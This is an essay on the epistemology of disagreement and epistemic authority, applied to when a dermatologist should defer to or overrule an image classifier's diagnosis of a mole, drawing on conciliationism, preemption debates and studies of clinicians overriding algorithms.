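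Kelly thinks that even someone who reasoned correctly should sometimes give weight to dissent. In another of his examples, a mathematician finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture, but one colleague after another independently declares it unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less certain. He claims that a person who judged the evidence correctly needn't change her view as much as one who misjudged it, but the no-guidance objection applies to this claim too.

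Conciliationists can also reply that they don't discard the evidence. Elga's rule counts the dermatologist's verdict, which is informative only because it responds to how moles look. If she counted this mole's appearance separately, giving it the weight she thinks it deserves, she would be counting her disputed reading twice.

The objection is stronger against a version of the rule that considers only her verdict of "benign" and ignores whether she hesitated over the mole. Elga's rule can take her hesitation into account if she has some idea how reliable she is when she hesitates.

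She also doesn't have to set aside evidence that nobody disputes. Justin imagines that Rory's colleague Max, who normally knows as much common history as she does, denies that the Black Death happened. On Justin's version of the independence principle, Rory may not dismiss Max by citing what everyone learns at school, but she may cite a magazine article that she has read and he may not have read. Justin admits that the boundary is unclear. The dermatologist might likewise cite old photographs, which the classifier never received, showing that the mole hasn't changed in twenty years. She should count them as additional evidence only if her 80% record comes from cases in which she had no such photographs, because otherwise the record already reflects their value.

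### People as thermometers

White (2009) writes in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers* that I treat you as a thermometer when I use your beliefs as more or less reliable signs of the facts. If I treat myself the same way, it seems I can't trust my convictions over yours unless I already had reason to think I was more likely to be right. Many people find this an odd way to regard oneself. Unlike a thermometer, a clinician can reconsider her judgment and give reasons for it.

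According to Justin, David Enoch develops the worry into an argument based on the claim that we can't step outside our own point of view. To the dermatologist, the classifier's label contradicts the fact that the mole is benign, not just her opinion that it is. She may therefore count the label as a mistake and think less of the classifier. Enoch accepts that she should also lose some confidence in her own verdict, because she knows she is fallible.

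Justin replies that knowing you are fallible in general is different from having evidence that someone has just made a mistake. Suppose two copy-editors count the errors in many texts. In 80% of cases they agree and are right, in 10% they agree and are wrong, and in the other 10% they disagree and each is right half the time. Before comparing counts, an editor can be 85% confident (the 80% plus half of the last 10%), which already accounts for her general fallibility. Once the two disagree, she knows this is one of the cases in which she is right only half the time.

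The dermatologist still has to reason carefully when she thinks of herself as an instrument, because her 80% record comes from careful readings. If she only glanced at the mole because the software would settle the matter anyway, that record would no longer apply to her reading. White himself suggests that our situation as thermometers may be less bad than it seems.

Kelly uses instruments to make a different objection, that it is odd to let opinions overwhelm all other evidence. Litmus paper is evidence of acidity because its colour is a reliable sign of acid, and a person's opinion is evidence for the same kind of reason. He imagines an engineer who builds a rain-predicting machine that is right 70% of the time, as are the engineer's peers, and asks why a peer's prediction should count differently from the machine's. Conciliationists could answer that the machine is a peer too, but Kelly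 calls this "somewhat desperate". In the dermatologist's case, though, treating the mole classifier as a peer just describes the situation. And she sets her reading aside because it is in dispute, not because opinions outrank other evidence. A biopsy result would outweigh both her opinion and the classifier's label.

### Can two bad readings make a reasonable belief?

Suppose the evidence supports a hypothesis to degree 0.3, but two peers badly misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They give each other's opinions equal weight and settle on 0.8. Kelly objects that conciliationism makes this a reasonable credence for both of them, although neither had good grounds for a high credence before they met. The problem is worse if a person's own opinion counts as evidence even when nobody else has given one, because then anyone who is generally competent would be reasonable in believing whatever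 she happened to conclude.

One reply is that splitting the difference is necessary for a reasonable belief but not sufficient, so people who misjudged the original evidence remain unreasonable. Kelly shows that this has an awkward result when only one of two peers judged the evidence correctly. After they talk and split the difference, they have the same evidence and the same credence, yet only one of them is reasonable.

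A better reply separates how good a reading is from what it is reasonable to believe given that reading. Suppose that two dermatologists, each right 80% of the time, independently misread a melanoma as benign. If half of such moles are malignant, then the dermatologists, and anyone else who knows only their verdicts and records, should think the mole is 94% likely to be benign. A senior colleague can still fault both readings, but the dermatologists' confidence isn't foolish given what they know about their own reliability. Kelly is right that it would be foolish if they had only their records to go on and nobody had ever checked those records.

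### Disagreement about disagreement

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism, so a conciliationist, who thinks she should move towards her peers' views, apparently has to move away from conciliationism itself. Weatherson points out that she can't avoid this by denying that her critics are peers on this question. Conciliationists hold that dissent on a question isn't enough to show that someone is a poor judge of it, so they can't treat the critics' rejection of their view as a sign of incompetence.

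Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that a view cannot be right if it tells people to give ground on every subject, because it can give incoherent advice about disagreement itself. He defends a partly conciliatory view, on which people should give ground on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement. This exception can look like special pleading, but it does remove the incoherence.

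Justin tries to answer the charge of self-defeat without an exemption. The charge often assumes that peers who disagree must suspend judgement. If they average their credences instead, and most of them favour conciliationism while only a few firmly reject it, their average credence in it could still be high. So the view needn't undermine itself, but whether it does depends on how opinion is divided. Justin himself says the view has received "largely negative attention" since philosophers introduced it.

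A dermatologist doesn't need to settle this dispute. She wants a rule for diagnosing moles, and the classifier doesn't evaluate that rule. Even if she is unsure whether conciliationism is true in general, she can see from the records that she is usually wrong when her diagnosis differs from the classifier's.

### Can every rule give way to doubt?

In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat*, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2014) argues that no set of rules can let evidence of error defeat a belief in every case. Suppose one rule tells the dermatologist to call a mole with certain features benign, and another tells her to withdraw that verdict if she has probably misapplied the first. In the case where her reasoning is sound, both rules apply and conflict.

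She might combine her rules into a single rule that covers every situation. But someone could give her evidence that she had misapplied it, such as evidence that tired doctors make mistakes with probabilities. If she should then stop following the combined rule, she needs another rule for what to do next. If she should keep following it, a belief can be rational even when she has strong evidence that it isn't. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that this can happen, and sees no need to limit it to the highest-level rule.

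Christensen accepts the conflict instead, and says that one response can be best even though it breaks a rule. Schoenfield isn't worried about a regress, because treating some complex reasoning as an instrument doesn't commit anyone to treating all inference that way. The dermatologist has good evidence that people misread moles, but usually no evidence that she has misunderstood which of two track records is better. If she did get such evidence, she could ask a rested colleague to do the calculation. She can therefore doubt her reading of a mole without doubting everything else, though this won't satisfy someone who wants a complete theory of rational belief.

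Justin treats this as an open question about higher-order evidence in general. He claims only that if such evidence should change what we believe about the world, conciliationism probably follows.

### Does aiming at accuracy favour giving way?

In *Deferring to Doubt* (2022), Schoenfield considers a detective who works late and concludes that Lucy stole some jewels. A trusted partner then says that the detective's late-night conclusions have been no better than chance. The detective might reply, "I am often wrong at this hour, but the evidence shows that Lucy is the thief, so tonight I was lucky and got it right." The independence principle forbids this reply, and Schoenfield asks why anyone who only wants the truth should accept the principle. We also can't defend the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow without relying on what we have learned from past experience, yet we keep that belief.

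To distinguish the two cases, Christensen and Katia Vavova have proposed that people should give up a belief if they have good independent reason to think it mistaken, but not if they merely lack independent reason to think it correct. The detective's bad record at night is such a reason, but nobody has comparable evidence against the belief about the sunrise.

Schoenfield thinks this distinction is no use to a person who is deciding what to believe. If the detective still relies on the disputed reasoning, setting it aside looks like throwing away good information. If he has stopped relying on it, he already has no grounds for thinking that Lucy did it, so he has nothing left to decide. Schoenfield concludes that giving way to doubt happens to us, and that we can't settle it by deliberating about the truth.

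Schoenfield's own discussion suggests an answer for the dermatologist. Someone who sends a robot to Mars, knowing that it miscalculates when its battery is low, will program it to discard calculations made on a low battery, but not to doubt everything. Before a patient arrives, the dermatologist is in much the same position. She has no opinion about the mole to defend, and she can use past biopsies to choose the policy that will make her beliefs most accurate. Schoenfield warns that this kind of explanation can't answer a sceptic, because it assumes that the past is a guide to the future, but a dermatologist can safely assume that. Her difficulty comes later, when she is looking at a mole that seems benign and the policy seems to be making a mistake.

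Schoenfield's 2025 paper raises a more technical problem. Suppose a pilot treats her reasoning as an instrument that reports what her gauges support. If she learns that the instrument works no better than chance, she should return to whatever she believed before the reading. She will then end up undecided only if she started out undecided about whether the gauges support her having enough fuel. But if she started out that way, the gauges alone should leave her undecided about the fuel, so they support neither answer. She should then conclude that her judgement that they support one of the answers is false.

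Schoenfield sketches a repair in which the pilot is uncertain, before she thinks it through, about what she would conclude on reflection, rather than about what is rational. She normally trusts that conclusion, but she stops trusting it when she learns that she is short of oxygen. This fits the dermatologist well. She doesn't know the answer until she has studied the mole, and she then reaches a verdict about the mole, which a pathologist can check. Justin likewise defines peers by the accuracy of their beliefs rather than by their rationality.

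### Absurd verdicts

Even conciliationists think some verdicts are too absurd to take seriously. Elga borrows an example from Christensen in which two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates that each owes $28 while the other calculates $280. In a more extreme version that Christensen published in 2007, the second friend's figure for each share is more than the whole bill. The first friend should clearly stick with the original answer, even though the two have been equally reliable in the past.

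Elga thinks his rule explains why. Before doing the sum, the diner would have expected to be right if she and her friend disagreed and his answer struck her as insane. This explanation depends on her not knowing how her answer strikes him. If he finds it equally insane, and each of them has turned out to be wrong in about half of such disputes, she should again think that either of them could be right.

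Christensen gives a different explanation. Suppose you have checked a simple sum several times with pencil and calculator and got 17, and your friend claims to have done the same and got 13. Two people who were both sober, sincere and careful would almost never disagree like this, so probably one of you is joking or confused, or didn't really check. You know that you are not joking and that you did check, so the problem is probably with your friend. Kelly has objected that nobody really reasons this way, but that isn't a strong objection to an account of what justifies the diner. Bogardus (2009), in *A vindication of the equal-weight view*, supports equal weight but finds both explanations inadequate.

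Some algorithm outputs are like the $280 share. A classifier that must label every picture benign or malignant will give one of those labels to a photograph of a shirt button. Another program might diagnose a complication of pregnancy in a man, or report a tumour wider than the arm it is in. The clinician can reject these outputs without relying on the skill in dispute, since anyone can recognise a button. She also has a likely explanation for the error, such as a mislabelled file or the wrong photograph.

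The case is different when a classifier labels a harmless-looking mole malignant. Some melanomas do look harmless, so the label may be surprising, but it isn't impossible. Knowing that she is sincere, sober and careful also doesn't help the clinician as it helps Christensen's diner, because a dermatologist who learned long ago to misread a faint pattern can be all of those things. If the classifier gives the mole a 99% probability of malignancy, even the asymmetry in Elga's example may be gone, because the classifier then gives her verdict as low a probability as she gives its verdict.

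The exception can even make a hidden error harder to correct. If she has learned to see the faint pattern as a sure sign of a harmless mole, the label "malignant" will seem most absurd to her on the moles she misreads. Her sense of absurdity deserves weight only if it has a good record of its own. A clinic could check this by listing the labels its dermatologists found absurd and biopsying those moles too. If the classifier turned out to be right about two-thirds of them, as it is in her other disagreements with it, she would have no extra reason to reject a label because it seemed absurd.

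## When may she overrule the algorithm?

If the dermatologist accepts the classifier's label every time they disagree, she diagnoses 90 moles in 100 correctly but gives up eight correct diagnoses of her own. If she could pick out even some of those eight, she would do better than the classifier alone. Philosophers who write about authority disagree over whether she should try.

### Preemption

Preemptionists think she shouldn't overrule the algorithm. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that a legitimate political authority gives people reasons that replace, or preempt, their own reasons for acting. In 2012 Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. She argued that when people learn what a recognised authority believes, that fact should replace all their other reasons for and against the claim. As Jäger explains in *Epistemic Authority* (2022), they can remember those reasons but should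 stop basing their belief on them.

The main argument for preemption appeals to track records. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* presents it through Raz's example of someone deciding whether to sell shares. All she knows about a financial expert is that the expert gets such decisions right more often than she does. If she always follows the expert, her error rate falls to the expert's. If she gives her own judgement enough weight to prevail sometimes, she makes mistakes at her own higher rate in those cases.

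The same reasoning applies to moles. The dermatologist and the classifier agree about 74 moles in every 100 and are both right about 72 of them. Of the other 26, as before, the classifier is right about 18 and she is right about 8. If she sticks to her own verdict in half of those 26, with no way of telling which half to choose, she can expect to be right about 85 moles in every 100, instead of the 90 she would get right by always deferring.

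### What the argument leaves out

Raz's argument supports choosing the algorithm's answer, but the clinician also has to decide how confident to be. Suppose that half of such moles are malignant, and that if the algorithm labels a mole malignant, the probability of malignancy is 90% before she looks at it. If she then judges the mole malignant too, the probability rises to 97%, and if she judges it benign, it falls to 69%. A strict preemptionist would ignore her own judgment and stay at 90% in both cases, so she would choose the more probable answer but have the wrong credence.

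Keren, himself a preemptionist, raises a related difficulty. A shareholder has only two options, because putting off the decision is in effect deciding not to sell, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the dermatologist suspends judgement whenever she and the classifier disagree, she has 72 true beliefs and 2 false ones, compared with 90 true and 10 false if she always defers. She gives up 18 true beliefs to avoid 8 false ones, which is an improvement if avoiding a false belief matters more than 2.25 times as much as having a true one.

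Keren also denies that being more reliable is enough to make someone an authority. He imagines Al, who knows nothing about a question, and Sue, a second-year student who is slightly less likely than Al to get it wrong but is still very likely to be wrong. Al has no better source than Sue, but that doesn't justify him in believing her. The same can be true when there are many possible diagnoses. In the earlier example with six, when the algorithm and the clinician disagreed, the algorithm was more likely to be right than she was but was still wrong more than half the time.

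The most important gap for a clinician is that the argument treats all disagreements as alike. If she overrules the algorithm in m cases and is right in a share s of them, the number of correct final diagnoses changes by

m(2s − 1)

compared with always deferring. So overruling helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases in which she does it. The dermatologist starts from 8 in 26. To get above half, she needs a ground for overruling that turns up more than 2.25 times as often when she is right as when she is wrong (18 divided by 8).

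If she overrules the classifier only when a surgeon's ink surrounds the mole, she might do so in 4 of the 8 disagreements in which she is right and 1 of the 18 in which she is wrong. She would then be right about 93 moles in 100. If she instead overrules it whenever she feels sure, she might do so in 6 of the 8 and 12 of the 18. She would then be right about 84, which is worse than never overruling it. The track-record argument therefore rules out overruling the classifier whenever she feels sure, but not overruling it only when she sees ink.

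### A narrower kind of preemption

Some preemptionists accept exceptions of this sort. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* argues for deference without relying on track records. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein rejected the idea that any two events either are or are not simultaneous. Her everyday experience seems to contradict him. But Einstein had the same everyday experience, knew much more, and reasoned better about all of it. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she will probably count it twice or give it the wrong weight, so any view she reaches that differs from his is likely to be less rational.

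Grundmann therefore says the argument doesn't apply if Sara has reason to think that she knows something relevant that Einstein didn't, that he was relying on reasons from outside his field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. Grundmann considers such cases unusual when a layperson consults an expert.

A dermatologist often has relevant evidence that an image classifier lacks. Unlike Einstein, who had almost certainly experienced whatever Sara had, a classifier that receives only a photograph has no information about the patient's history or the rest of her skin. Grundmann's argument still allows the dermatologist to use that evidence.

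Grundmann's argument also assumes that Sara would go wrong by departing from the expert's degree of confidence, but a dermatologist who is given only a label may not know the classifier's. It may print "malignant" for a mole it scores at 51% and for one it scores at 99%. Her own reading can help her guess which score is closer, even if she saw nothing that wasn't in the photograph. Grundmann's case for ignoring her reading would be much stronger if the classifier gave a well-calibrated probability that already reflected everything she could see.

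He also concedes that the argument weakens when someone has poor evidence that the supposed expert really is an expert. A dermatologist whose only evidence for the software is a colleague's recommendation should not let it replace her own reasoning entirely.

### The total evidence view

Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy hold versions of the total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict carries great weight but a person considers it together with her own reasons. According to Jäger, Lackey thinks preemption is never the right response, but he and Dormandy accept it in some circumstances, such as when a person is clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

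Jäger illustrates the problem with preemption using the philosopher Józef Bocheński's story about learning to fly. Bocheński had carefully planned a long flight that passed over one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and left without answering. Bocheński followed him, but had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered the reasons for the original plan.

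Constantin and Grundmann reply to cases in which a layperson knows better than an expert. For example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann say the layperson may trust her eyes because the astronomer is no better than she is at seeing whether a comet is there, so the question lies outside the astronomer's domain of authority. Jäger finds this reply odd because the layperson would have used the same method if she had seen the comet, so the astronomer would apparently have lost authority over the question even though the prediction was right.

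The reply is still useful if read as a point about methods. Nobody should defer to an expert about something she can check just as well herself. But the dermatologist and the classifier both judge moles by looking at them, and the classifier is better at judging moles like this one.

The two camps also disagree about reasons the authority has already considered. Preemptionists say that using them again is double counting. Dormandy argues that an authority's verdict and a person's own reason together support a claim more strongly than the verdict alone, as long as the two are consistent and logically independent and neither makes the other less likely.

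This isn't always true. Suppose a classifier never labels a mole malignant unless its border is irregular. Once the dermatologist knows that the label is "malignant", the irregular border gives her no further evidence, although it meets all of Dormandy's conditions. But her reading does add evidence whenever her errors are at least partly independent of the classifier's, as in the fall from 90% to 69%. So neither camp can settle by general argument how much her reading should count, because that depends on how far her errors overlap with the classifier's. A clinic can estimate the overlap from its records.

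Keren gives preemptionists another argument, which is that trusting someone includes having reason not to take certain precautions. In his view, someone who checks a speaker's claim against all her other evidence doesn't trust the speaker, just as parents who put cameras all over the house to watch the babysitter don't trust the babysitter. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren still has to show when it is rational to trust so completely. Jäger's answer is convincing for medical software. A hospital that checks a classifier's labels against biopsies trusts the classifier only partly, and it learns from those checks how much trust the classifier deserves.

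### Lange's four conditions

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the total evidence view to AI. He thinks the standard objections to preemption are even stronger when the authority is an AI system. One is that authorities don't know everything. People who see a system's impressive record may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account, and they can't check because it is opaque. Another, from Lackey, is that preemption leaves people who grew up trusting bad authorities stuck with them. Lange adds that human authorities may hesitate or contradict themselves when something is wrong, while an AI system may give no such signs. Finally, he objects that a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an opaque verdict has no reasons left to base her diagnosis on.

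Lackey's objection matters less for moles than for subjects in which the authority also influences what people read and hear, because a pathologist can examine a mole without consulting the classifier. The last objection is also overstated, because a dermatologist who defers still has the classifier's record as a reason for her belief. She does lose something important if she no longer understands why the mole is malignant, but a patient who believes a blood test result also lacks that kind of understanding.

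Lange proposes that people defer to an AI system with an established advantage by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain in which developers validated the system. A classifier tested only on adults has labelled a child's mole.
- **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a series of false alarms on freckled skin.
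- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks this justifies human oversight as a means of reaching the truth, as well as on grounds of responsibility and autonomy, because someone has to notice when one of the conditions holds. He also expects it to slow experts' loss of skill, since they must stay engaged to notice. But he admits that few current systems meet the standard for deference. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close, if they have had rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can question odd results.

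In practice, his rule is closer to preemption than his description suggests. He says the system's output should join the user's own reasons instead of replacing them, but if none of the four conditions holds, she defers whatever she thought of the case. Grundmann also allows her to use evidence that the authority lacked. So both would tell the dermatologist to adopt the label when her only reason against it is her own reading of the photograph. They differ mostly on how confident she should then be.

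### Can software be an authority?

Preemptionists and their critics were originally writing about people, and it is disputed whether their arguments apply to software. Rico Hauswald thinks some AI systems could count as artificial epistemic authorities, and Lange agrees. On their approach, an authority must be better placed to find the truth and able to help others find it, but it doesn't need beliefs or intentions.

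Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) disagree, arguing in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have, so a system's accuracy alone cannot oblige anyone to rely on it. They say that when a person uses such a system successfully, the two form a hybrid that can be both an expert and an authority. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's summary, *New Publication*, they conclude that AI on its own can have only weak authority, in certain contexts.

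Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that if large language models can't take responsibility, they can't be epistemic authorities. Boisseau, in a 2026 paper listed on PhilPeople, rejects the analogy between trusting an opaque AI system and trusting a human expert whose reasoning a layperson can't follow. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, not that it is an expert, though they think a system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

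Much of this dispute makes no difference to what the dermatologist should believe. If the classifier is right more often than she is, its label is strong evidence, as a thermometer reading is, whether or not the classifier counts as an authority. Its lack of accountability affects who must answer to the patient, but does not make the label less likely to be true.

But Ferrario and colleagues are right that understanding has practical value. A human specialist who saw something unfamiliar might say so and ask for more tests. A classifier that must label every picture gives no such warning, so the clinician has to notice unfamiliar cases herself. Treating the dermatologist and the classifier as a hybrid expert doesn't remove this task, because when they disagree, the hybrid has no settled verdict until she decides which to follow.

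### Broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a good reason to overrule a formula. A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick to the formula. It has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in the data used to build it. But anyone can confirm that the leg is broken, and a man who has just broken his leg is obviously unlikely to go to the cinema that night.

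A dermatologist might have a broken-leg case if the dark spot in the photograph came off when she wiped the skin with alcohol. She then knows the spot was dirt, so the classifier's accuracy on moles is irrelevant.

Meehl meant this as a narrow exception to following the formula. He later wrote that when a person's judgment differs from the formula's prediction, she should follow her judgment if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

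Studies comparing experts with formulas support his caution. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. But these figures compare an expert's own predictions with a rule's, so they don't show what happens when an expert sees the rule's answer and can overrule it.

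*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes an experiment by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians used intelligence test results to identify progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule got 83% of new cases right. Experienced clinicians got 58% right on their own and 75% when they also had the rule's answer. For inexperienced clinicians, the figures were 63% and 68%.

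The rule's answer therefore helped both groups, but both would have done better to accept it every time. For every hundred cases, the experienced clinicians' departures from the rule caused eight more errors than they corrected, and the inexperienced clinicians' departures caused fifteen more. Both groups worked from the same test results as the rule, so they had little chance of knowing something it lacked. Dawes and colleagues conclude that clinicians who are free to override a rule do so too often. They also suggest that clinicians who made fewer exceptions might beat the rule, but say that nobody had tested this adequately.

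People who do have extra information don't necessarily use it well either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations about releasing defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it didn't have and to overreact less to striking events. Bail decisions are very different from diagnoses, but the study shows that some people can override an algorithm well, and that most people with the same freedom don't.

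Experiments with radiologists support the same conclusion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which radiologists received an AI system's predictions, contextual information about the patient that the system lacked, or both. The contextual information improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings.

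That result raises a problem for the total evidence view as practical advice. Weighing all the evidence together is the best policy for a clinician who gives each piece the right weight, but one who overrates her own reading may do better to follow the algorithm except in a few kinds of case she has listed in advance.

The evidence about clinicians' overrides in ordinary practice is more limited. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, for example, couldn't tell whether radiologists were right to reject the blood-clot software's findings. Overrides may also add little, since Ruffle and colleagues' brain-tumour model improved by less than two points when it could use the radiologists' opinions. That model was designed to combine those opinions with its other information, so radiologists choosing their own overrides might not have gained much either.

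Overruling a machine can also do serious harm. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a person overruled a computerised safety system. They think there has been far too little research on patients harmed when someone overrules a correct AI system.

### Which exceptions survive a hidden error?

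Suppose the dermatologist unknowingly misreads the faint malignant pattern and wants to apply Lange's conditions. Some of these conditions will still protect her patient, but others could let her error affect the decision again.

The dermatologist can check for domain mismatch fairly safely. She can find out from the developer's documents which ages, skin types and parts of the body the validation study covered, and she can see that the patient is a child without interpreting the faint pattern. But a mismatch only removes the reason to think the classifier is more reliable than she is. A kind of mole that is missing from the validation study may be rare, and she may be bad at judging it too. If so, she should be unsure and has reason to get more evidence.

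She has to be more careful with signs that the classifier is unreliable. If pathologists have examined the moles it labelled malignant, and an unusual number from freckled patients turned out to be benign, she has evidence of a recurring error. But if she relies on her memory of a dozen labels that were "obviously wrong", and nobody checked those moles, they may all be malignant moles with the faint pattern. In that case, she would be using her own errors as evidence against the classifier that could correct them.

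An authority that contradicts the algorithm can help a great deal if it is independent. Suppose that half of such moles are malignant, and that a second classifier, also right 90% of the time and with errors independent of the algorithm's and the dermatologist's, labels this one benign. The probability of malignancy falls from 69% to 20%. She can weigh this evidence using the two systems' records, without relying on her own reading of the mole. But independent authorities can be hard to find, because developers may have trained both systems on the same photographs, and her colleagues may have learned the same mistake she did.

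When a clinician has evidence that the algorithm lacks, she can be right about the fact but wrong about its significance. The dermatologist may know that the mole has been there since childhood, which the classifier couldn't have learned from the photograph. Her hidden error doesn't cast doubt on that fact, but it could lie in what she thinks the fact shows. If she wrongly believes that a mole present since childhood can never become malignant, she will overrule the classifier with a true and relevant fact and still be wrong. Everyone knows what the broken leg prevents in Meehl's example, but the significance of a medical fact is often a matter of expert judgement, so she should have support for it from outside her own impressions, such as a published study or the clinic's records.

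It also matters how she found the fact. When the classifier disagrees with her, a clinician who looks hard enough can nearly always find something that wasn't in the photograph. Suppose she finds such a fact in 7 of the 8 disagreements where she is right and 14 of the 18 where she is wrong. All 21 facts may be true, but if she overrules the classifier every time she finds one, she will be right about 83 moles in 100, instead of the 90 she would get right by always deferring. To guard against this, a clinic could agree beforehand on the grounds for overruling, record which one she used each time, and later check the results against biopsies, including biopsies of some moles she judged benign.

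An algorithm could help with this record-keeping. Grote and Keeling describe an "auditing model", in which software checks clinicians' performance across groups of patients. A cardiologist might learn, for example, that she does worse with patients who regularly use cocaine, whose hearts may behave irregularly. If somebody had established the correct diagnoses, an audit could show where the dermatologist does better or worse than the classifier, even if she hadn't noticed her errors herself.

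### Clinical intuition

Many clinicians would say this leaves out their most important reason for overruling a machine, the trained sense that something about a case doesn't fit. Bjerring and Busch allow that such tacit knowledge may sometimes excuse a clinician from following a superior system, but expect her to justify the exception. Pozzi and colleagues object that this treats the clinician's trained sense as inferior from the start. They point out that clinicians and AI systems draw on different information and make different kinds of mistakes.

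In their main example, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, based on how similar patients fared. Dr Parker prefers to wait and monitor the patient, who seems stable and is worried about the drugs after a bad experience with them. Dr Parker learned some of this from a conversation that the system had no part in.

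That is a good reason to take Dr Parker's view seriously, but it supports her use of what the patient told her more than it supports relying on intuition. Tacit knowledge includes both a real sensitivity to things a clinician can't put into words and habits that nobody has corrected. The dermatologist's mistake about the faint pattern would feel to her like expert perception. So Bjerring and Busch are right to ask for a justification, but she needn't explain what she saw. A record showing that she is usually right when she has this feeling and the classifier disagrees would be enough.

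### A missing fact and an unchanged opinion

Suppose the dermatologist says that a pathologist sampled this mole in March and found it benign, and that the classifier didn't have this result. A colleague can look up the report, check that it concerns the same mole, and ask how often such samples miss a cancer. These checks don't depend on how the dermatologist reads the mole, and she would have the report whether or not she was prone to misreading the faint pattern. Both Grundmann and Lange would let her use it.

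Suppose instead that she says, "I've looked at it again, and I still think I'm right." In every 26 disagreements, she has misread 18 moles and read 8 correctly, and she could say this just as sincerely about any of them. Her verdict and her first recheck are evidence, but the classifier's 63% chance of being right already takes both into account.

Grundmann compares reasons like this to the look of an object under coloured light. Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets will still look red however often Fred checks, but that is no evidence that his colleague is wrong, because they would look red under the lamp whatever their colour. To reject his colleague's claim, he needs a different kind of evidence, such as someone else's word that the colleague was lying. The comparison is too strong in one respect, since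 the lamp makes Fred's impression worthless, while the dermatologist's reading keeps some value. But she too needs a different kind of evidence to overrule the classifier, and looking at the case again doesn't provide it.

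## Does it matter that the algorithm cannot give its reasons?

Suppose a colleague, rather than a classifier, had called the mole malignant. The dermatologist would ask why, and the colleague might point to some faint lines at the edge and say that such lines often mean melanoma. The dermatologist saw the lines too, but she was taught long ago that they were harmless. They now know which step they disagree about and can look it up in an atlas of skin tumours. If the atlas supports the colleague, the dermatologist has found an error that she would not have found by rechecking her own reasoning.

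From a bare label she learns only that somebody has made a mistake, not where to look for it.

How much the algorithm's reasons would improve her diagnoses depends on what she would do without them. She and the classifier disagree about 26 moles in every 100, of which she gets 8 right and the classifier gets 18 right. If she would keep her own verdicts, she gets 80 of the 100 right, and reasons that exposed half of her 18 errors would raise this to 89. But if she would defer every time, she already gets 90 right. Since she would already have adopted the classifier's answer wherever they disagreed, reasons would make her diagnoses more accurate only if they sometimes exposed the classifier's mistakes.

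### The case for wanting reasons

Kempt and Nagel, who proposed the rule of disagreement, think a physician can treat the inner workings of an interpretable system as reasons and argue with them. When the system is opaque, they write, a disagreement is "merely decided in favour of one side". Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu quote this remark and develop it in *Critical Engagement* (2026). For them, critical engagement means that a practitioner finds out why a system made its recommendation, assesses those reasons, and then keeps or changes her view.

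Lim and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, a doctor favours treatment X, but a transparent system recommends treatment Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are genetically prone to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In the second, the system is a black box, so she can either stick to X, which is probably worse, or switch to Y without knowing what was wrong with X. Lim and colleagues think she may lose some integrity by switching, because she acts against her own convictions.

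The worry about integrity seems overstated. If the dermatologist believes from the records that the classifier is probably right, she is using her own judgement of the evidence when she adopts its label, as she does when she accepts a surprising biopsy result. Lim and colleagues' argument about what the doctor learns is stronger. The doctor who found out about the genetic risk will remember it with her next patient. A dermatologist who defers on every mole with faint lines will give those patients the right diagnosis, but she will still misread the lines whenever the software is unavailable.

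Lim and colleagues treat transparency in medical AI as a benefit to weigh against accuracy, not as a requirement. They consider the benefit smaller in emergencies, when nobody has time to study the algorithm's reasons.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a less accurate system may sometimes be better for patients if clinicians can understand it. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because less accurate tools put patients at risk. Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy in a test doesn't guarantee a benefit to patients, since clinicians may misunderstand the output or refuse to use the software.

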